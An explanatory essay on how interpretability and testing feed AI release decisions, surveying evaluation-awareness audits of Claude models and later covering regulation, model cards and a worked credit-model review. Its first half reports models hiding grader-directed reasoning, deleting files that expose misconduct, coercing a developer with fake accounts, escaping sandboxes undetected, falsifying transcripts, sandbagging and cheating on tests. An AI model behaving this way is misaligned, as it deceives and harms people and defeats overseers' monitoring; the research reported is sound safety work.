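Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. The model's outputs had already raised concerns. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version in artificial scenarios, it remarked without prompting that it was being evaluated in 16.6% of them, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous remarks of this kind in 58% of cases, compared with 22%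 for Opus 4.1. The new model also deceived less often in Apollo's tests, but Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because it was aware of being tested.

Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test doesn't work if the model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features became more active between an early snapshot of a language model, saved during training, and the final model. One of their tests was a set of honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. On these, the feature they labeled "fake or suspicious content" grew most, and a feature for machine-generated text was also in the top ten. They measured activations on the honeypot prompts but not on the model's answers, so remarks in the answers can't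 explain the growth. On ordinary training documents, the features hardly changed.

The top ten also included features for JavaScript code and for the ends of polite requests, so someone had to decide which of the ten mattered. Features for sinister AI personas and for prompts about misaligned AIs had become less active, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model's behavior had really improved.

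The researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5 with older versions through the scores that each gives to every possible next token. They exaggerated the differences by sampling from

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a 3 in the amplified model. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 didn't treat the scenario as a test, but the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have leaned slightly toward the same conclusion without writing it.

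### Suppressing the awareness

The researchers tested whether awareness affected behavior by steering the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehavior with awareness suppressed |
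|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. But suppressing most of them raised the misbehavior rate to no more than 5%, and in some cases the rate did not rise. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount caused no misbehavior, so the effect was not just general damage from steering.

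In one honeypot, the model could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. It normally refused without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted the files. An evaluator who read only the original refusal would have had no reason to discount it. But this is a single scenario, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. Some directions might have mixed awareness of being tested with ethical caution. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior, but it can't rule it out.

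The comparison with earlier models is more reassuring. Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. The difference from Sonnet 4.5 is large on sabotage, but on the honeypots, 9 and 11 cases out of 100 are too close to tell apart. The comparison probably understates Sonnet 4.5's improvement, because Sonnet 4 may also have recognized some of the tests and nobody suppressed its awareness. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the improvement over earlier models, but not all of it.

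The earlier snapshot was more sensitive to having its awareness suppressed, and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots as a result. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behavior in ways that don't depend on recognizing a test.

### A thousand samples

Steering doesn't show how much these features matter when the model isn't being steered. To find out, the researchers took ten samples from each of the 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the features predicted which of the 1,000 samples would contain misbehavior. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few samples without a mention were left for comparison.

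Among samples that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly. The predictions were even less accurate when the researchers used only the activations on the prompts. A prompt produces the same activations in all ten samples, so this second analysis compares 100 prompts, not 1,000 separate cases. The features explain only a small part of why the model behaved well in one sample and badly in another.

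Anthropic released the model and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems available at the time. The audit mainly reduced the company's confidence in its tests. Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

The result may not carry over to other models. When researchers later repeated the suppression on a newer model, it mentioned tests less often but misbehaved at nearly the same rate. The newer model's good behavior may have depended less on awareness of being tested, or the researchers may not have suppressed the part of that awareness that affected its behavior.

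### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Evaluation awareness persisted after developers changed their training methods. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research at Apollo and elsewhere, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. When Apollo helped train a model to avoid scheming, the researchers removed every example that mentioned an evaluation from the early training data, but such mentions still became more common during later training.

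According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, that training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise of about two points is too small to explain a fall of nearly 13 points. The training may have worked, or unstated awareness may also have increased, and the transcripts don't show which.

Longterm Wiki reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was so aware of being evaluated that Apollo, an outside tester, could not meaningfully assess its alignment. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes assessors who answered "Uncertain" when asked whether they agreed that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. The assessors noted that artificial honeypots are less informative when a model can recognize them.

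Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave white-box methods a much larger role. The researchers monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning and used internal evidence to study the model's reckless actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. They again measured and suppressed evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview mentioned evaluations about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and how the model phrased them than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. A model can therefore mention evaluations more often even if its awareness of them has hardly changed.

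*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic found training cases in which the model internally worked out how a grader would score it without mentioning this in its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment. Someone who read only the transcript would have seen no warning, so these cases are a better example of what internal inspection can add than cases in which a model openly says it is in a test.

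According to the same analysis, the program that assigned rewards accidentally had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases. This could have trained the model to write reasoning that looked good. Anthropic doesn't know how large the effect was.

None of these findings seems to have determined whether Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The company restricted access to selected partners because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained.

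### The incidents that changed the rating

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low a few months earlier. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

In one of these incidents, at AISI in July, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when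 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

In this case, the model's false belief that it was in a simulation may have contributed to the harm. Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, so evaluators can't correct for that suspicion by assuming that the model will behave worse in real situations than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

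XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. Training may have improved, or the models may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Repeating the test with that awareness suppressed would help settle this, although the Sonnet 4.5 results suggest the answer could depend on the scenario and on which direction is suppressed.

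### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card contains a new measure of evaluation awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes and criticizes.

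An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The internal readouts contain no sign of awareness |
| 2 to 5 | The evidence is weak, or awareness is present but not connected to anything the model does |
| 6 to 10 | The readouts connect awareness to a specific choice or action |

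Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript in which the model clearly recognized the test but acted no differently would score 5 or lower, so the share of transcripts with any awareness of the test could be well above 43%.

The definition also requires the judge to decide that awareness shaped a choice, and readouts of activations are weak evidence for such causal claims. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, similar tools did not help AI agents predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. Steering would test causation more directly.

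Cheema argues that unclear wording and incomplete results make it hard to know how common awareness was. A more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and never in the 43% where awareness of being tested shaped a choice. If it would have misbehaved in 10% of those transcripts without that awareness, its overall rate would have been 1% + 43% × 10% = 5.3%. If it would have behaved equally well, the rate would still have been 1%. If awareness had made it more willing to attack people it believed were simulated, the rate without awareness could have been below 1%.

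An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that models often cheat on and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Share of attempts with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

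This was a matched-pair test, so it needed no access to activations. Its author calls the work very tentative. It covers only one honeypot, which was unusually obvious, and only the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. It also measures how the model behaves when told about a test, which may differ from how it behaves when it only suspects one.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average on the author's broader benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with an exploitable flaw. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and mainly differs in taking shortcuts less often in honeypots. If so, its benchmark score overstates how honest it would be in ordinary work.

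The rating for misalignment risk stayed at low. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but ultimately sets its risk ratings by "vibes". He still tentatively agrees with the rating. The 43% isn't tied to any threshold, so it is hard to say what level of awareness would have changed the rating.

### Why transcripts are becoming less informative

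Evaluators have less need for internal evidence if they can learn what a model is doing from its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

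AISI also asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test measures what the model can do when asked, not how often it would try to escape unprompted.

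*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%, because considering the possibility of a test is a much weaker condition than acting on it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that newer OpenAI models can often recognize tests too.

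How a model interprets a task can also affect its score. In tests Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5, Apollo found that an early version sometimes underperformed when the prompt suggested that a high score would lead developers to remove its knowledge. So a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

An evaluator can look for this by giving a model the same tasks under two framings and comparing the scores. Suppose a model completes 50% of the tasks under a neutral framing and 30% when the prompt mentions such a consequence. Someone who saw only the second score would underestimate the model's ability by two fifths. Comparing the scores doesn't explain the gap, but inspecting activations might help to.

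### Near-term tools and unfinished explanations

The two best-known interpretability teams have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures its progress with experiments. The paper's motivating example is from Anthropic, which suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and answered a practical question about a test without fully explaining how the model worked.

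Anthropic's team followed a year later and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a transcript may not reveal. The team already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for production monitors, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

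Some critics question who does the assessing. In the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, older Claude models graded many of the answers and reviewed summaries of the model's behavior during training. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it describes. If models from one family share a blind spot, several checks that look independent could miss the same fault. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) raise a related concern about monitors built from a developer's own models, and propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims.

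Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic seems to be the only large developer that publishes it in such detail when it releases a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't appear to publish comparable white-box audits with their models, though OpenAI does use internal evidence. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents inside the company.

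The lack of internal evidence also affects investigations after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes during a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations or interpretability in their 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. Agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

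Henry attributes the gap partly to the tools. Google DeepMind's team had already warned that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length, a description that fits that incident. Inspecting activations would have given the investigators evidence beyond what the agents wrote, but nobody has yet shown that current methods could have explained such a long episode.

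## How test results and explanations enter a release decision

When a release decision is due, an evaluator may have test scores and several kinds of explanation for a model. Researchers disagree about how much the explanations should count and whether good enough tests make them unnecessary.

### The case for explanations and the case for tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a model doesn't need an explanation if its mistakes do little harm, or if it addresses a well-studied problem and has proved itself in real use. They consider explanations necessary when nobody can fully define the goal as something to measure. For example, a developer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender may not have a complete definition of fairness. They distinguish this problem from ordinary uncertainty,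 which statistics can handle. An explanation lets a person check the model's reasoning against the parts of the goal that the metric leaves out.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible account of why something should work. He draws on medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and where it is still unclear how lithium stabilizes mood. Some treatments with a convincing mechanism turned out to be useless or harmful in trials. He would limit each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

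In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to the available explanation methods. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray influenced the model but not which feature there did, and a doctor may assume it was the one a doctor would look for. They recommend thorough validation instead of explanations of individual predictions, though they think explanations can help developers and auditors.

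Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying their reliance on a model or preventing discrimination. They can often achieve these ends without it. A good record of reliability can justify relying on a model, and an auditor can look for discrimination in the training data and the model's decisions.

### Where the premises conflict

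These positions partly overlap. Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for well-validated systems would cover London's example of aspirin. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that explanations are needed and still deny that current methods provide them. Rudin makes similar criticisms of post hoc explanations, but concludes that developers should build interpretable models.

People disagree about whether tests can cover everything that matters before release. The drug trials London cites measured what happened to patients who took the drug. In the pneumonia project, a held-out test couldn't reveal the asthma error, and a trial that sent patients home on the model's advice would have revealed it only by endangering them. Researchers found the error before any such trial by reading a rule. Drugs are also an imperfect comparison because a drug is the same compound in every hospital, while a model's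 inputs change with the scanner and the staff's habits. Results from a model's trial in one hospital may therefore apply less well to the next than a drug trial's results would.

Krishnan's alternatives work only for aims that somebody has specified, so they don't address Doshi-Velez and Kim's worry about unspecified ones. Experiments on whether explanations reveal unspecified faults have had mixed results so far. Explanations exposed a text classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, but people shown explanations mostly missed a model's reliance on blurred backgrounds. In Jabbour's trial, explanations didn't clearly help doctors resist a biased model.

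Experiments also can't settle the moral question of whether people are owed reasons for decisions about them. A refused loan applicant may want reasons in order to correct a mistake in their file or improve their chances next time, and a model's accuracy, however high, doesn't provide those reasons. London's argument is about which treatments make patients better off, so it leaves this question open. Legislators have largely decided that credit applicants are owed reasons.

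### What the rules require in late 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Performance evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but these requirements don't apply yet | Required | Users must be able to interpret the output; no particular method required |
| EU consumer credit directive, automated assessments | Applies since November 20, 2026, through national laws | Not part of this right | Required if the consumer asks |
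| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | Not part of the notice to applicants | Specific reasons for a refusal |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Issued April 17, 2026; not enforceable | Recommended | One option among several |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft; not binding | Recommended | Clear information for users recommended; no particular method required |

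The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, including many medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A lender that releases a model before December 2, 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years by not changing its design significantly.

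Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's amended articles, which require developers to test a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. Developers must also check their data for bias and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figure, so a lending model and a cancer detector can have very different standards.

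The Act is less specific about explanation. The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any ability to explain outputs "where applicable", and results for particular groups "when appropriate". The people overseeing the system must be able to override it, and the developer must help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. A developer could probably meet many of these requirements with clear performance figures and warnings, without an attribution map.

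The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that anyone using a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

The credit directive creates a stronger right to an explanation. Article 18(8), as reproduced by LawPlayer, lets a consumer ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. The directive applies from November 20, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

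In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, assumptions and data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the outputs match what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

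*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, covers interpretability under conceptual soundness. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical, so a bank could rely on the comparisons. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The document also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The agencies behind the guidance plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

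The legal significance of a gap in results between groups has also changed. Disparate impact is the theory that a neutral policy can be discriminatory because of its effects. The US consumer finance regulator removed this theory from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The law firm thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree. On October 29, two organizations sued over the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). A lender that stops measuring results by group because of the new rule would be relying on the rule surviving in court.

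The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was published in January 2025 and is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It recommends what an application to market such a device should contain, including evidence of performance in relevant subgroups, and how to manage the device throughout its life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the guidance is a priority for fiscal 2027.

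The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows a manufacturer to describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking how it should evaluate generative AI devices before release.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and records its version, intended uses, underlying data, metrics and known limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted results for each group and for combinations of groups, as in *Gender Shades*, so that a buyer could see more than an average. The FDA's draft includes an example model card, and the instructions that the EU will require contain much of the same information.

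The system cards that accompany large language models are usually much longer than model cards and also cover dangerous abilities and safeguards. The developer usually writes both kinds of card and chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

A model card is most useful for a release decision if it states the threshold for each test and when the developer set it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a result met the original threshold or the developer changed the threshold afterwards. Anthropic reported a 43% figure for evaluation awareness without stating a threshold. A card should also identify the exact version tested and list the tests that failed.

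Even a complete card may describe something different from what people will use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the problem as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *B* is the behavior in use, *M* is the model, *S* is the software around it, such as prompts and tools, and *C* is the setting, including the users and their supervision. They imagine two hospitals with the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to it, and the other makes it ask about allergies and current medicines first. The two systems can give very different advice, and no test of the model alone can distinguish them.

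One study tested whether a prompt could make a model help users check its answers. Across 180 transcripts from three frontier models, the same prompt raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another, so an evaluator can't assume that a safeguard that worked with one model will work with its replacement. None of the 11 benchmarks in the study's main audit scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

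### What independent evaluators need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems. It calls for access to weights and activations, and to information such as training data and the developer's own test results. How much of this access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being evaluated.

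| Claim to check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The model is accurate, calibrated and fair to each group | Many runs of the exact version, plus labeled cases that record people's groups |
| A suspected cue doesn't affect decisions | The ability to change inputs and run the model again |
| The label measures the right thing, and the test cases were new to the model | Records of the training data and labels |
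| Retraining won't change the model's behavior | Retrained copies, or the training code and data |
| Suspicion of a test didn't cause the good behavior | Activations, and the ability to alter them |
| The product is safe in use | The complete system, with its prompts, tools and safeguards |

A lender can check the first two claims itself if the vendor lets it run the model enough times. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks validate what they buy. If a vendor refuses the access needed to check an important claim, the buyer should treat that claim as untested.

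Privacy law can also limit access to data about people's groups, such as their ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendment extends an exception that allows the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Regulators can sometimes demand more than buyers can. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, and can appoint independent experts.

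### Reviewing a lending model

Suppose a bank wants to replace its credit scorecard with a boosted-tree model that predicts default. The model has 30 features, including postcode but not ethnicity. To avoid testing only on people the old scorecard accepted, the bank has made small loans to 20,000 randomly chosen applicants and waited to see who repaid. Before looking at the results, the reviewers agree on these rules:

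| Check | Would stop release | Would call for another test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall errors | They cost more than the current scorecard's | The difference is within the margin of error |
| Results by group | The model refuses good payers in any group more often than the scorecard does | It refuses good payers in one group more than twice as often as in another |
| Calibration | Predictions near the cutoff are wrong for everyone, even after recalibration | They are wrong for one group |
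| Attribution | Nothing | A possible stand-in for ethnicity ranks high |
| Direct test | The suspected feature changes decisions for the worse | The feature doesn't explain the problem |

Of the 20,000 borrowers, 2,000 defaulted. The model would have refused 1,200 of them, along with 1,800 people who repaid, so its accuracy is 87%, compared with 90% for lending to everyone. The model still passes because its errors cost less. A default costs the bank $1,000 and turning away a good payer costs it $100, so the model's errors cost $49 per applicant, compared with $60 for the current scorecard and $100 for lending to everyone.

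The applicants volunteered their ethnicity for the test. In group A, 9% of the 16,000 people defaulted, compared with 14% of the 4,000 in group B.

| Good payers refused | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current scorecard | 8.8% | 21.0% |
| New model | 7.6% | 20.0% |

The new model is no worse than the scorecard for either group, so the result doesn't stop release. But the model refuses good payers in group B 2.6 times as often as in group A. By Chouldechova's formula, the different default rates would produce a ratio of about 1.6 if the other two measures were equal across the groups, so the rest of the gap needs an explanation.

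**Calibration.** With these costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 9%. The reviewers look at 1,100 people just above that cutoff, whose predicted risk averages 12%. Overall, 10.2% of them defaulted, which is close enough to pass. But the default rate was 12% among the 700 people in group A and 7% among the 400 in group B. The model overestimates the risk of group B applicants near the cutoff, and many of them would have been worth lending to.

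Applying the same recalibration to both groups can't fix this, because the same prediction is right for group A and too high for group B. A separate correction for each group would use ethnicity to decide who gets a loan, which US lending law generally forbids. So the reviewers need to find out what the model is responding to.

In the SHAP values for the 400 group B applicants, postcode raises the predicted risk more than any other feature. Neither a high nor a low value for postcode can establish whether the model is fair, but this result gives the reviewers a hypothesis to test.

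In the direct test, the reviewers replace each of the 400 applicants' postcodes with that of someone in group A who has similar income, debts and payment history, then run the model again. Matching on finances avoids combinations of postcode and finances that are missing from the training data. As a control, the reviewers also substitute postcodes from similar applicants in group B.

| Substituted postcode | Refusals that became approvals |
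|---|---|
| From group A | 240 of 400 |
| From group B | 20 of 400 |

The model clearly relies on postcode, which could be justified if those areas were riskier. But of the 240 people whose refusals depended on their postcode, only 12 defaulted on their loans (5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8.5%). Postcode was making the model refuse people the bank should have wanted as customers, so the model is not released and goes back for repair.

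If the group A postcodes had changed only about 20 decisions, that would have refuted the suspicion about postcode, but the gap would still have needed an explanation. If 15% of the 240 had defaulted, postcode would have been improving the predictions. Whether the bank should use it would have been a legal and moral question, which more accuracy tests could not answer.

The developers retrain the model without postcode. The reviewers have to repeat every check, because this is a new model and other features may act as proxies for postcode. They also need new test loans, since the first 20,000 influenced the repair. Suppose the errors again cost about $49 per applicant, the model refuses 8% of good payers in group A and 14% in group B, and its predictions near the cutoff are now right for both groups. The reviewers can then approve the model under the rules they set.

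The attribution saved them little work in this case, because they could have substituted each of the 30 features in turn for all 400 people with only 12,000 predictions. Such a search is harder when the fault depends on a combination of features, or when the input is an image and nobody has a list of possible cues.

The bank still has to give refused applicants its reasons, and it can check those reasons in the same way. If a letter gives high debt as the main reason, lowering the debt in that applicant's record should noticeably reduce the predicted risk. If it doesn't, the letter is wrong, even if the SHAP values support it.
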